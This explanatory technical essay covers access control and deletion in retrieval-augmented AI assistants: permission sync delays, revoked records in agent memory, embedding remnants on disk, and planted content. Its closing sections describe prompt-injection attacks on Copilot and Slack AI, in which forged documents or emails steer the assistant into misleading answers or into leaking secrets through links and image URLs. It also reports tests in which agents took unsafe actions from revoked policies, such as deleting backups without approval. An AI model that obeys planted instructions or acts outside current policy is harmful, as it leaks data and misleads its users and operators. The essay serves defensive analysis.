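Most indexes need two records to decide who may read a chunk: the document's ACL, which might list the human resources group, and the group's membership. If an owner removes the group from a memo's ACL, the ACL on every chunk has to change. If an employee leaves the group, the memo's ACL is still correct, but the membership record is out of date for every document the group may read.

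| Change at the source | Copies that go stale |
|---|---|
| An owner removes a reader from the memo | The ACL on each of the memo's chunks |
| An employee leaves human resources | The copied group membership, and any ACL that lists the group's members one by one |
| An administrator restricts a folder | The ACLs of all the files that inherit from it |
| Someone moves the memo to a stricter folder | The ACL on each of the memo's chunks |
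| An owner withdraws a sharing link | The ACL, if the ingestion program copied the link's permissions |
| A new employee gets a former employee's email address | Every permission stored under that address |

Permission changes to a folder are easy to miss because the files inside it look unchanged. Some products identify people by email address, so a reassigned address can identify the wrong person. AWS tells Bedrock customers to detect reassigned addresses themselves before passing an identity to the service.

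*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that a document removed from the index can still influence cached prompts and summaries.

The same thing can happen when only the permission changes. Suppose the employee asked about pay while still in human resources, and the system cached the answer. Reusing answers only for the person who first asked doesn't help, because the same employee is asking again. The system has to record which documents each answer came from and check the permissions on those documents again before reusing it. A summary needs the same record, since its ACL depends on the ACLs of the documents it combines.

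### How long a revoked permission lasts

Suppose a company copies permissions into its retrieval index once a day, and its staff revoke 40 permissions spread evenly over each day. A revoked permission keeps working until the next sync, which is 12 hours away on average and can be almost 24. The number of revoked permissions that still work climbs from zero after each sync to 40 just before the next, so it averages about 20.

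A sync also takes time to run. If it reads all the permissions at the start and publishes them at the end, then

average delay = T/2 + d

stale permissions at any moment = r × (T/2 + d)

where T is the time between syncs, d is how long a sync takes and r is the rate of revocations. A daily sync that takes three hours raises the average delay to 15 hours and the number of stale permissions to 25. The table leaves out the running time.

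| Time between syncs | Average delay | Stale at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 20 |
| 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.4 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 0.01 |

Revocations come in bursts. A company might revoke hundreds of permissions in one afternoon during a reorganisation, and a failed sync would leave them all in the index for another day. But a stale permission does harm only if its holder asks a question that retrieves the document it covers. People who leave a company usually lose their login as well, so the greater risk is probably someone who changes department and keeps using the assistant.

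AI agents make the same delay more dangerous because they search quickly. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) shows that, when a permission expires after a fixed time, the number of unauthorized operations can grow in proportion to the agent's speed. An agent that runs 100 searches a minute could run 72,000 in 12 hours. The paper proposes permissions that expire after a set number of operations instead, so the limit is the same at any speed.

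### Schedules, change events and live checks

A full scheduled sync is simple, and it corrects earlier mistakes because it reads everything again. It can also put a heavy load on the source. Merge's *Understanding Access Control Lists (ACLs)* gives the example of a SharePoint limit of 5,000 requests an hour for individual ACLs. At that rate, reading the ACLs of a million files one by one would take more than eight days. Many systems therefore fetch only what has changed since the last sync, but this works only if the source reports a new permission as a change. Otherwise, a memo can look up to date when its permissions have changed but its text has not.

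The source can instead notify the index of each change. Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* says these notifications typically arrive within minutes. *Connector refresh rates*, from the workplace search product Glean, warns that changes aren't visible immediately after a notification, because Glean still has to fetch the content and update its index.

Notifications can also get lost, for instance while a server restarts. If nothing else corrects the index, a revoked permission could remain in it indefinitely. Glean's connectors can use scheduled crawls to catch changes that notifications missed, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reconciling code indexes periodically.

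A change log is more reliable than separate notifications. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes one in Google's authorization system of the same name, which stores permissions for Drive, YouTube and other products. A program requests every change since a given point and receives the changes in order, with a marker that shows where to resume if the connection drops. Even with a log, a single addition or removal can require tens of thousands of updates in Zanzibar's own index of nested groups.

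*ARACDE* (2026), a design for adding an outside permission service to databases, is stricter. When a policy changes, the service sends every connected database an instruction to clear its cached decisions, and if any database fails, the service cancels the change. No cache can then contradict the policy. But a single unreachable database can also block a revocation, which leaves the old permission in force everywhere.

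With live checks, the assistant checks the user's access to each candidate document at the source for every question, so a revocation takes effect at the next question. Pang and colleagues note that a search often needs tens to hundreds of checks. Zanzibar answers more than 95% of its checks within 10 milliseconds, but a company that calls another firm's service can't count on that speed. If SharePoint's limit of 5,000 requests an hour applied and each question needed five requests, the assistant could answer only 1,000 questions an hour.

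A permission check is live only if it queries the system where people change the permissions. Maheshwar's *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC*, on the website of the vector database company Pinecone, demonstrates such a check. A user, Kim, asks how many paid holidays she has and gets the answer. Maheshwar then removes her access to the document, and the next answer no longer contains the figure. In the version that filters before the search, the program fetches the list of permitted documents again after the removal. If it had reused the earlier list, Kim would still have got her answer.

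The permissions in that demonstration originate in SpiceDB, an authorization database. OpenFGA points out that for documents from Google Drive, Confluence or SharePoint, a separate program has to copy the permissions into the authorization system. Even a very fast check against that copy can use outdated permissions.

### When the source can't be reached

If a live check fails, the system can withhold the document or fall back on its last copy of the permission. Bedrock withholds the document, which is safe, but an employee who searches for the travel policy and doesn't find it may conclude that there isn't one. AWS says error responses identify failed permission checks, but its *Document-level access controls* says that a faulty Google Drive configuration causes documents to be missing from results without an explicit error. If an administrator replaces the connector's key without updating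 the stored copy of the key, everyone loses access to that source through the assistant.

According to Microsoft, Azure AI Search returns an error for the whole search if it can't evaluate permissions, for example because Microsoft's directory service is down. This interrupts more work than leaving out the documents whose permissions can't be checked, but nobody mistakes the outage for an absence of documents.

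According to DataRobot's *ACL hydration*, the company's vector databases keep applying the last permissions they received, even if the sync has stopped working. Searches continue, but permissions revoked since the last successful sync stay in effect until someone repairs it. Administrators can see how many minutes out of date the identity data is, so they should at least set an alert for when the delay grows too long.

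A system should never respond to a failure by widening access. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports that a working company platform did this. When the platform failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, it fell back to a global login, and the user could reach material outside that workspace. The engineers fixed it by making the request fail in that case.

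### New text under an old permission

A stale permission is more harmful when it exposes text that its holder was never allowed to read. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem and describe two ways it can arise.

In the first example, Alice removes Bob from a folder's ACL and then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its permissions. If the system ignores the order of these changes, Bob may be able to read the new documents. In the second, Alice removes Bob from a single document's ACL and then asks Charlie to add text to the document. If the system checks the new text against the old ACL, Bob can read it.

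The second case can easily arise in an index that copies text more often than permissions. Suppose that at 10:00 the owner of the salary memo removes access for a colleague who has moved to sales, and at 10:05 someone adds next year's salaries. If the index copies the new text within minutes but updates permissions only overnight, the colleague can look up next year's salaries for the rest of the day.

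Zanzibar prevents the first case by giving every permission change a timestamp that respects the order of events, and by evaluating each check as of a single moment. Bob was removed before the documents moved into the folder, so any check that applies the folder's permissions to them also reflects his removal.

For the second case, Zanzibar uses a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie. When Charlie saves his addition, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token that contains a timestamp. The application saves the token together with the new text. When Bob later tries to read the document, the application sends the token with its request, and Zanzibar has to use permission data at least as recent as the token:

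time of Bob's removal < time in the token ≤ time of the permission data

In the salary example, the token's timestamp is 10:05. A server whose permission data ends at 9:58 has to fetch newer data before it answers, and that data includes the removal at 10:00.

The token guarantees that the permissions are at least as recent as the text, but not that they are current. If nobody has edited the memo since January, a server given a January token could use slightly outdated permissions and miss a very recent removal. Google accepts this because tolerating slightly old data lets most checks use a nearby copy. Only about one check in 100 carries a token less than ten seconds old.

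To use these tokens, an index has to store one with every chunk, matching the version of the document that the chunk came from, and send it with each permission check. The source's permission system also has to issue them. An index that relies on copied permissions could apply a simpler version of the rule. It would record when each chunk's text last changed and the time up to which its permission data is complete, and return a chunk only if

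time up to which permissions are complete ≥ time of the last edit

If group memberships sync separately, the system should use the older of the two permission times. The edited memo would then stay hidden until the next permission sync, unless a live check approved it. New documents would appear later for everyone. The rule also needs a safety margin because two systems' clocks may disagree.

### What vendors document

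Delays vary widely between products, and often between two kinds of change in the same product.

| Product | How permissions update | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search with SharePoint (Microsoft) | A file's own permissions update at the next successful indexer run | Changes to a parent folder, library or site need a manual refresh |
| Gemini Enterprise (Google Cloud) | Users and groups sync on a schedule, from every 30 minutes to every 7 days | The incremental sync, every 3 hours by default, leaves out identity data and deletions |
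| Bedrock (AWS) | Permissions update at each sync, with a live check for SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence | No live check for Amazon S3 storage or custom sources |
| Vector databases from DataRobot | The system polls Google Drive and SharePoint, with a delay of about a minute | New users may wait up to an hour for access |

Azure's exception for folders is serious because restricting a folder is the obvious way to protect many files at once. Microsoft warns that permissions in the index stay stale until someone triggers a refresh. Automatic updates for single files are new and still in preview, and earlier versions copied a file's permissions only when they first indexed it.

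Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how soon Azure AI Search applies a change in group membership. The guide to permission checks says the service fetches a user's group memberships when the user searches, so a change would take effect almost at once. But the service's overview lists group membership among the changes that appear only after a sync. A customer should check by removing a test account from a group and timing how long its access lasts.

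Copilot connectors, which bring outside data into Microsoft's assistant, used to update permissions only in a full crawl, by default once a day for most connectors. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) lists more frequent updates as generally available from July 2026. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026) describes a filter on copied permissions followed by a live check with Google Drive to guard against stale data.

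No vendor or research group appears to have published a measured rate of stale access, meaning how often people receive text after losing permission to read it. The nearest figure comes from Budigi and Sirigiri, who tested a split-system design that updates a document's metadata and embedding separately and found an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between the two updates. That figure doesn't include the time a permission change takes to arrive from SharePoint.

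Companies can measure how often the permissions in their own indexes are stale. Microsoft's *View your connection details and errors* describes counts of items that are out of sync or have incomplete ACLs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support* (2026) announces tools for auditing document permissions in the index, and a company could compare those permissions with the ones at the source. Sampling recent revocations would be best, because most permissions rarely change and a random sample of documents would understate the problem.

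### When a short delay is acceptable

The argument for tolerating a delay is that someone who loses access to a document could already have read it and may have kept a copy. One more hour of access then adds little harm, while a live check slows every answer and can fail when the source is down. DataRobot considers a delay of about a minute acceptable for most uses and ten minutes unacceptable, but gives no evidence for either limit. Even a delay of a few hours would probably do little damage for travel policies and project plans.

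That argument fails if the person never read the document. An employee may have had access to thousands of files and opened only a few, and an assistant can find the interesting ones in seconds. It also fails for text added after the revocation, and for accidental sharing. If someone shares the salary folder with the whole company by mistake and corrects it an hour later, most staff won't have noticed. But if a daily sync ran during that hour, the assistant could keep answering questions from the folder until the next day.

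Sensitive material therefore justifies a live check. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* recommends connectors that fetch data live, without indexing it, for sensitive sources. Google Cloud cautions that search quality may be lower without an index. Amazon's two-stage design avoids that trade-off by searching the index and checking only permissions at the source. A revocation takes effect at once, but a newly granted permission waits for the next sync because the first filter still excludes the document. For salary or medical records, that delay is usually less harmful than letting someone read a document after their access has been revoked.

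A live check confirms permission only at the moment it runs. An agent might read the memo at 10:00 and deliver a report at noon, after its user has lost access. Tallam compares checking permission at the start of a task, at each retrieval and before delivery. Checking only at the start misses later revocations, checking at each retrieval can stop a task halfway, and checking only before delivery can waste all the work. For sensitive documents, it makes sense to check at each retrieval and again before delivery, since abandoning a report does far less harm than leaking one.

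## Whether revoked and deleted records stop being used

A permission check can confirm that an employee may read last year's travel policy, but not that the policy still applies. A company that wants people to stop using the policy can replace it, hide it from searches or erase it. These steps have different effects, and an operator who has taken one may believe they have taken another.

| What the operator does | Intended result | What may remain |
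|---|---|---|
| Replaces the policy | Answers follow the new one | The old text, ideally marked as out of date |
| Hides the record | Searches no longer return it | The text and its embedding, in storage |
| Erases the data | Nobody can recover it, even from the raw files | Copies that someone made earlier |

Companies often have good reason to keep a replaced policy, for example so that an auditor can check which travel allowance applied last March. *TRACE* (2026), a method for managing agents' memories, also distinguishes between whether a record is usable now and whether it is historically correct. If a traveller changes destination, an earlier recommendation may no longer be usable, but it can still be historically correct.

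### Agents that follow revoked policies

Many memory systems for AI agents use soft revocation. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the system marks the old one as invalid but keeps it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether the mark stops agents from acting on the old fact. It examined five systems: Graphiti, Zep (which uses Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee.

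Each of the nine scenarios paired a revoked record that allowed a harmful action with a current policy that forbade it. In one, the old policy let staff send personal data to outside vendors. The researchers loaded both records and asked an ordinary question. An agent read the search results and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models.

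In some tests, the researchers wrote the revocation into the system directly. In others, they supplied plain text that described the change and left the system to update its own records. The systems failed in three ways:

| Failure | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| The system didn't record the revocation | cognee, langmem and mem0, when working from plain text |
| The system recorded it but didn't show it to the application | Zep |
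| The application could see the mark, but the search returned the record anyway | Graphiti, and mem0 with its default filter switched off |

When given plain text, Zep recorded the revocation in six of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and the other three systems in none. An application that uses Zep can't filter out revoked records, because the search results don't include their status.

The main results come from tests of Graphiti and the altered version of mem0 in which revocations were written in directly. Both returned the revoked record in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). Shen and colleagues suggest that the revoked policies ranked higher because their wording was more absolute. They wrote the nine pairs of policies themselves, so real policies might rank differently.

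Only the Graphiti result reflects a product's default settings. With its normal filter on, mem0 withheld the revoked record, and none of 810 trials ended in the unsafe action. The paper's summary says that no system enforces revocation by default, which is too strong for mem0. Its filter works if the record is marked, but mem0 didn't mark the record when it had to detect the change itself.

The agents received only the text of each record, without its date or status, so they had no reliable way to tell which policy was current. GPT-5.5 took the unsafe action in 33% of trials, and the other models ranged from 15% to 60%, with no clear link to capability. Agents chose the unsafe action 81% of the time when the prompt contained no rule against it and 13% when it did. The trials with and without a rule used different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure how much the rule helped. Agents broke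 one rule, against deleting backups without written approval, in 46% of trials.

### Filtering before the agent reads

Shen and colleagues compared several remedies on the same two configurations.

| Remedy | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction in the prompt to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| An output filter that blocks actions that conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
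| A filter in the store that excludes records marked as revoked | 0 of 1,620 |

The instruction did little because the models still couldn't tell which fact was superseded. With Gemma 3, the unsafe rate rose slightly. The output filter did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies. An application that can identify those policies could instead remove them before the agent reads anything.

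The filter has to cover every search. A second agent is a poor check on the first if both search the same unfiltered store. In another test on Graphiti, one agent made a decision, and a second searched the same store for the action the policy required. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the second chose it too in 341 of 354 cases, because its search also returned the revoked policy. With the filter on for every agent, no unsafe actions occurred.

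### Why genuine records pass provenance checks

Checking a record's provenance (where it came from and who wrote it) can expose a forgery, but the revoked policies in these tests would pass the check because they came from the organisation itself.

The systems did not check retrieval-time validity, which is whether a record is still in force when someone reads it. Validity can change without any change to the record, unlike provenance, which is fixed once the record exists. If the finance department signs a policy in January and replaces it in June, the January signature will still pass verification in July, so the system also has to look up the policy's current status.

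A link to the source helps only if the agent follows it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents received six short memories and could look up the sources of two before making a decision. One memory contained a ban on repeating a discount, which a newer record had withdrawn. In the main experiment, six Claude and GPT models checked the ban's source only about a fifth of the time and followed the withdrawn ban in 116 of 150 trials.

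When the experimenter used one of the two lookups to show the models the current record, they followed it in 145 of 150 trials. But they rarely looked up a record's status themselves, and adding the date of the latest source record to each memory barely changed what they checked. In a store where the withdrawn limit applied to the most tempting action, a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action worked almost as well as choosing the right lookup for the models.

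### When no mark exists

Shen and colleagues also built a guard for systems that don't mark revoked records reliably. It first withholds any record with a visible revocation mark, then looks for pairs of records that share much of their wording but contain opposite terms, different numerical values or a different number of negations, and withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version used the search ranking to break ties, and on a system that gave no dates it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

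The guard helped mem0 most when the system had to work from plain text. With the guard, there were no unsafe actions on either version, compared with 5 and 24 out of 810 with the store's filter. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315. Zep splits a policy into several entries and revokes only some of them, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked entries.

When the systems worked from plain text, the guard also withheld 22 of the 132 current records that the searches returned, including 6 of 24 on mem0 with the default filter off. It withheld none of the 136 returned when the revocations had been written in directly. The guard withheld current records because two records can look contradictory when both are true. "The hotel allowance for Paris is 180 euros" and "The hotel allowance for Rome is 150 euros" share most of their words but contain different numbers, so the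 guard would probably withhold the older one.

Automatic revocation can hide records that are still true. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory system that stored a permanent allergy as a person's current state of health, then replaced that record with one about a passing cold. A filter that hides replaced records would hide the allergy. A company should therefore keep withheld records where a person can review them, at least when the system inferred the revocation itself.

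*Ground Truth First* also offers a simple way to preserve history, which is to include the earlier value in the current record, as in "The allowance is 80 euros; until June it was 60." With this format, a model answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly, compared with 72 when the system returned the old versions as separate entries. The difference is small, but the format also lets a filter exclude every replaced record without losing the answers to questions about past values.

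### Decisions based on a revoked policy

An agent that follows a revoked policy may save a record of its decision, such as approving a data export. This new record has no revocation mark, so the filter won't exclude it.

Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving unsafe decisions and giving new agents related tasks. When they saved each decision as an explicit record, the next agent took the unsafe action 72% of the time, even with the filter on. When they added the decisions as text in Graphiti's normal way, the rate was 7.5%, because the system kept only 22 of 358 decisions as current records.

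A filter that had been on from the start would have prevented the first unsafe decision, so the problem mainly affects companies that add one after their agents have already used revoked policies. These companies also need to find the decisions based on those policies, which is another reason to log what each agent reads.

### Hidden from search but still on disk

Policies that have been replaced can usually stay in storage, but personal data sometimes has to be deleted. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and hiding a record from searches may not satisfy that right.

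Deleting a record seems to hide it from search results. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records through the normal interfaces of five vector databases in 270 trials. None of the deleted records appeared in the top 40 results afterwards.

The same researchers argue that deleted records still influence searches, but their evidence is weak. They compared the top five results before and after deleting the record that ranked first. Another record has to take its place, so the results would change even if the deleted record no longer had any influence. The difference remained after they rebuilt the whole index, as one would expect if the record's absence caused it. The experiment suggests that someone who can compare results before and after a deletion may notice that a record is gone.

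Deleted data often stays on disk because many databases use soft deletion, which only marks a record as deleted. Removing a point from an HNSW graph can break paths that searches use, so it is quicker to leave the point in place and drop it from the results. *Ghost Vectors* tested this on ChromaDB by deleting 500 of 5,000 records. Searches no longer returned them, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file, practically unchanged.

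They also tested FAISS, a search library. The index type they used has no working delete function, so the embeddings stay unless the operator builds a new index. The evidence for Weaviate, a third system, is only indirect because the researchers couldn't read its files. Disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, and they inferred from this that the data remained.

Weaviate's *Vector index* says the database cleans up its deletion marks every 300 seconds by default. A reply in the company's forum thread *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate* adds that disk space isn't freed immediately even after all the marks are gone. Growth in storage soon after a deletion therefore doesn't show that the embeddings stay indefinitely. An operator who needs to be sure they are gone should inspect the files after cleanup, along with any backups.

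### What an attacker can recover

The attacker in *Ghost Vectors* has the raw index files, perhaps from a stolen backup or a badly configured storage account. Permission checks don't apply because the attacker never uses the database's search interface. They read the deleted embeddings directly from the files and use embedding inversion to reconstruct text from them.

The attack recovered 25.5% of the names of people and 46.4% of the places in 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, and a name and a place can be enough to identify someone. The reconstructions were otherwise rough. On 500 general Wikipedia texts, they scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, with 1 for a perfect match. Embeddings that the researchers had almost completely destroyed with noise still scored about 0.073, because the inversion model produces fluent general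 text whatever it receives.

The attack recovered 49.9% of patients' surnames from 1,000 invented clinical records, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes in MIMIC-III, where it scored below 0.01. The researchers attribute the low score to the inversion model having been trained on text like Wikipedia rather than doctors' shorthand. This is plausible, because further training on medical text raised the score to 0.077. A different method of generating the text raised it to 0.232, but only on the records the researchers retained for that test.

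*Ghost Vectors* shows that deleted medical embeddings can remain on disk, but because inversion failed on real notes, it does not show that an attacker can currently read much from them. The risk could grow, since someone who copies the files today can try again later with a better inversion model.

The paper also concludes that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used. Its evidence is that the reconstructed texts were similar to the originals when measured with three other embedding models, but this doesn't test an attack on those models' embeddings. When the researchers tried the attack on OpenAI embeddings, it scored only 0.020. Other inversion methods have recovered text from OpenAI embeddings, so the low score reflects the limits of this attack.

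### Erasing data by destroying its key

Overwriting every copy of a record is difficult, especially in old backups. An operator can instead encrypt the data and destroy the key. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this cryptographic erase and defines it in its glossary entry *CE* as destroying the keys so that recovering the decrypted data is infeasible. The definition comes from the federal standard *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025).

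*Ghost Vectors* proposes a method called epoch key rotation, which gives each user an encryption key for a given period, or epoch. After a deletion request, the system encrypts the embeddings, discards the key and creates a new one for later records. Without the key, the encrypted numbers look random, so a better inversion model wouldn't help an attacker. The inversion attack recovered no names or other personal details from the encrypted embeddings, and processing 500 of them took 2.5 milliseconds. However, the encrypted points stay in the graph as noise, and the share of correct results in the top ten fell to 90.4%.

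This works only if the key can't be recovered. SQLite, a common database, normally marks a deleted key's space as free without overwriting it, so an attacker may find the key in the same stolen files. The researchers recommend keeping keys in separate hardware or overwriting them before deletion. Customers have a harder time checking that a key held by a cloud provider is gone, and NIST (2025) says the revised standard clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable.

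It also fails if an unencrypted copy exists. The researchers acknowledge that embeddings copied before the key rotation remain readable. They criticise rebuilding the index for the same weakness, so the main advantage of their method over a rebuild is speed. Encrypting the embeddings before first writing them to disk would protect backups too, because every copy would then depend on the same key.

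### Copies in summaries

Fully erasing a record does not remove summaries that a model wrote from it, and those summaries may repeat details such as a user's door code. *Always-On Agents* notes that "forgetting" in agent memory often means only ranking old records lower, so the original record remains too.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, deleted the original record of a secret but kept a summary that contained it. A single question then recovered the secret from a small Qwen model in about two thirds of cases, and never from an otherwise identical agent that hadn't seen it. The summaries were word-for-word copies, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary summaries retain a secret. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted record, they recovered nothing. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026)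 found much the same, and replacing the summary with a redaction notice worked as well as rewriting it.

In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) used summaries and facts that a model had written. They planted 71 secrets in long conversations, deleted the original messages and gave an attacker all the files and current keys.

| Method of deletion | Secrets at least partly recovered |
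|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each record, or one for each epoch | 67 of 71 |
| Keys that also cover everything written from the record | 0 of 71 |

Separate keys protected the original messages but not the model's copies. In 60 cases, the exact secret was readable in a summary or saved fact. Some other cases revealed less, such as the fact that the user had mentioned a door code.

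The method that recovered nothing, Linera, calculates the key for each summary from the keys of every message the model saw when it wrote the summary. Destroying one message's key therefore makes all the summaries based on it unreadable, including copies in backups, and nobody has to find them first. But it also destroys summaries that had nothing to do with the secret. If a summary depends on f messages and a user deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance that the summary survives is

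(1 − p)^f

A summary is lost if any message it was based on is deleted. If users delete 1% of messages, a summary based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the summaries written from whole conversations but only 3.8% of those written from four messages at a time. The model also gave better answers with the four-message summaries. Having the model rewrite the lost summaries from the surviving messages restored the quality of the answers.

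Ameur and colleagues also found a simpler problem in mem0. When it deletes a memory, it writes the old text to a history file. In a small test, they asked mem0 to delete every memory about three secrets. No live memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in mem0's files.

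## Whether read permission protects against planted content

A permission filter checks who may read a text, but not who wrote it or whether it is true. A company's assistant can therefore quote a forged travel policy that every employee may read, even if all the permissions in the index are correct and up to date.

The permissions on a planted document are usually accurate, because the attacker wants people to read it. An employee who forges a policy shares it with colleagues, and an outsider who sends an email makes the recipient a permitted reader.

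### Four kinds of document

| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The employee may read it** | The current travel policy, which the search should return | A forged travel policy or a stranger's email, which a read filter lets through |
| **The employee may not read it** | The salary memo, which a read filter keeps out | A forged salary memo in the human resources folder, which a read filter also keeps out |

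Documents in the top right need other controls. A company can restrict who may write to a source, keep untrusted sources apart from trusted ones, or limit what the assistant may do after reading these documents.

The forged salary memo needs those controls too. The read filter keeps it from an intern, but the head of human resources is allowed to read it and could set someone's pay based on it. A read filter therefore limits how many people a planted document can mislead, but it doesn't protect those who have access to the document.

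These controls depend mostly on which account or channel a text came through, because screening misses many forgeries and attackers can fake dates and source names.

### Secrecy and integrity

Computer security has long treated secrecy and integrity as separate problems. Secrecy means keeping information from people who shouldn't have it. Integrity means preventing unreliable people or data from corrupting information that others rely on.

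David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known model of secrecy for the US military in the 1970s. It gives every program and document a secrecy level, S, and has two rules:

a program may read a document only if S(program) ≥ S(document)

a program may write to a document only if S(document) ≥ S(program)

The read rule keeps a program with low clearance from reading the salary memo. The write rule stops a program cleared for the memo from copying it to a public web page. Permission filters in retrieval systems work roughly like the read rule, but file owners can usually share their files as they like. In this model, owners can't override the levels. Most filters have nothing like the write rule.

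Kenneth Biba's model, from the same decade, protects integrity by reversing both rules. With I as the integrity level:

a program may read a document only if I(document) ≥ I(program)

a program may write to a document only if I(program) ≥ I(document)

Suppose outside email has level 1 and staff documents have level 2. Under strict use of Biba's rules, an assistant that edits staff documents needs level 2, so it may not read most web pages or an email from a customer, a supplier or a job applicant. If the company lowers the assistant to level 1, the assistant can read everything but can't change any staff document.

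Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything but its level drops to that of the least trusted text it has read:

new I(program) = min(I(program), I(document))

After reading one outside email, the assistant falls from level 2 to level 1. It can still answer the question, but it can't edit a staff document until it starts again with an empty prompt. This suits an assistant better, but the drop would happen often. If 20% of the chunks in an index come from outside and search results are drawn at random, a top-5 search returns at least one outside chunk 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

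Neither version of Biba's model stops a colleague from planting content if their documents have the same level as everyone else's. A company would need finer levels, such as a higher one for policies that the finance department has approved, and someone would have to assign them. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues note in *ConfusedPilot* (2024) that the work of managing labels has kept systems that track information this closely out of practical use.

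### Planted text from colleagues

RoyChowdhury and colleagues named their attack after the "confused deputy", an old problem in which someone with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for them. In their tests, the program was Microsoft 365 Copilot and the attacker was an ordinary employee who could put a document on the company's shared drive and share it.

The researchers set up a workspace for an invented company with three employees. A saleswoman wrote a false report that sales were collapsing and shared it with the sales director, so Copilot could read it under his permissions. Her first attempt failed because, when the director asked about sales, Copilot gave both her figures and the genuine ones, with a link to each report, so he could have seen that they conflicted.

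She then added a claim that her report took priority, and Copilot gave only her figures. Other added sentences made Copilot leave out the link to her report or refuse to answer. The attack also worked when she could read only half of the 500 genuine documents on the subject, although Copilot took 587 seconds to change its answer instead of 336. Restricting an attacker's read access is therefore a poor defence against planted content.

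The researchers measured how long each attack took to work, not how often it succeeded, so their results can't be compared with the success rates of laboratory attacks. They report no fix from Microsoft and no harm to customers.

A planted message can also expose secrets that its author isn't allowed to read. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes such an attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, in August 2024. The attacker, who needed only an account in the company's workspace, created a public channel, invited nobody and posted an instruction there. A colleague who had saved an API key (a password for software) in a private channel later asked Slack AI for it.

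Slack AI searched with the colleague's permissions and found both the key and the attacker's post. Its answer contained a link that would send the key to the attacker's website if the colleague clicked it. The answer cited only the private message, so the colleague had little chance of noticing that it also drew on the attacker's post.

Slack at first called the evidence insufficient and replied that every member can search public channels, as intended. The reply was correct about read permission, but the attack depended on that permission. A day later, after PromptArmor had published its findings, Slack patched the problem. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific" and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

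Slack AI had also just begun to search uploaded files. PromptArmor, which sells security monitoring for AI products, thought it highly likely that an outsider could exploit this by getting an employee to upload a PDF with hidden instructions, but it had not tested the attack.

### Planted text from outsiders

In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, anyone who could email an employee could plant the text, even without a colleague's account. According to Fortune (2025), the security company Aim Security spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked before it found the attack.

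The email got past Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions because it looked like an ordinary business request to its recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, the search could return the email together with internal files the employee was entitled to read. Copilot then put confidential details from those files into the web address of an image. The employee's software automatically loaded the image through a trusted Microsoft service, which sent the details to the attacker.

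Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10 in the public vulnerability record, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to *EchoLeak*.

The same research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot on December 3, 2026, under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that each attack started with an email the employee didn't have to open. Each could leak whatever the employee's Microsoft 365 permissions covered. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

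The attacks extracted data in different ways. One used Microsoft's Bing search engine to fetch an image. Another used a background service that processes saved files. The third ran code in a closed environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocks outgoing traffic. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* says the researchers reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, and Microsoft fixed them between September 17 and November 15. Cato knew of no affected customers.

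### Demonstrations and real incidents

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and none of the reports identifies a customer who lost data or acted on a false answer. TechRadar's headline attributes ReLeak to hackers and calls it a campaign, but the article describes research and says there was no evidence of real attacks.

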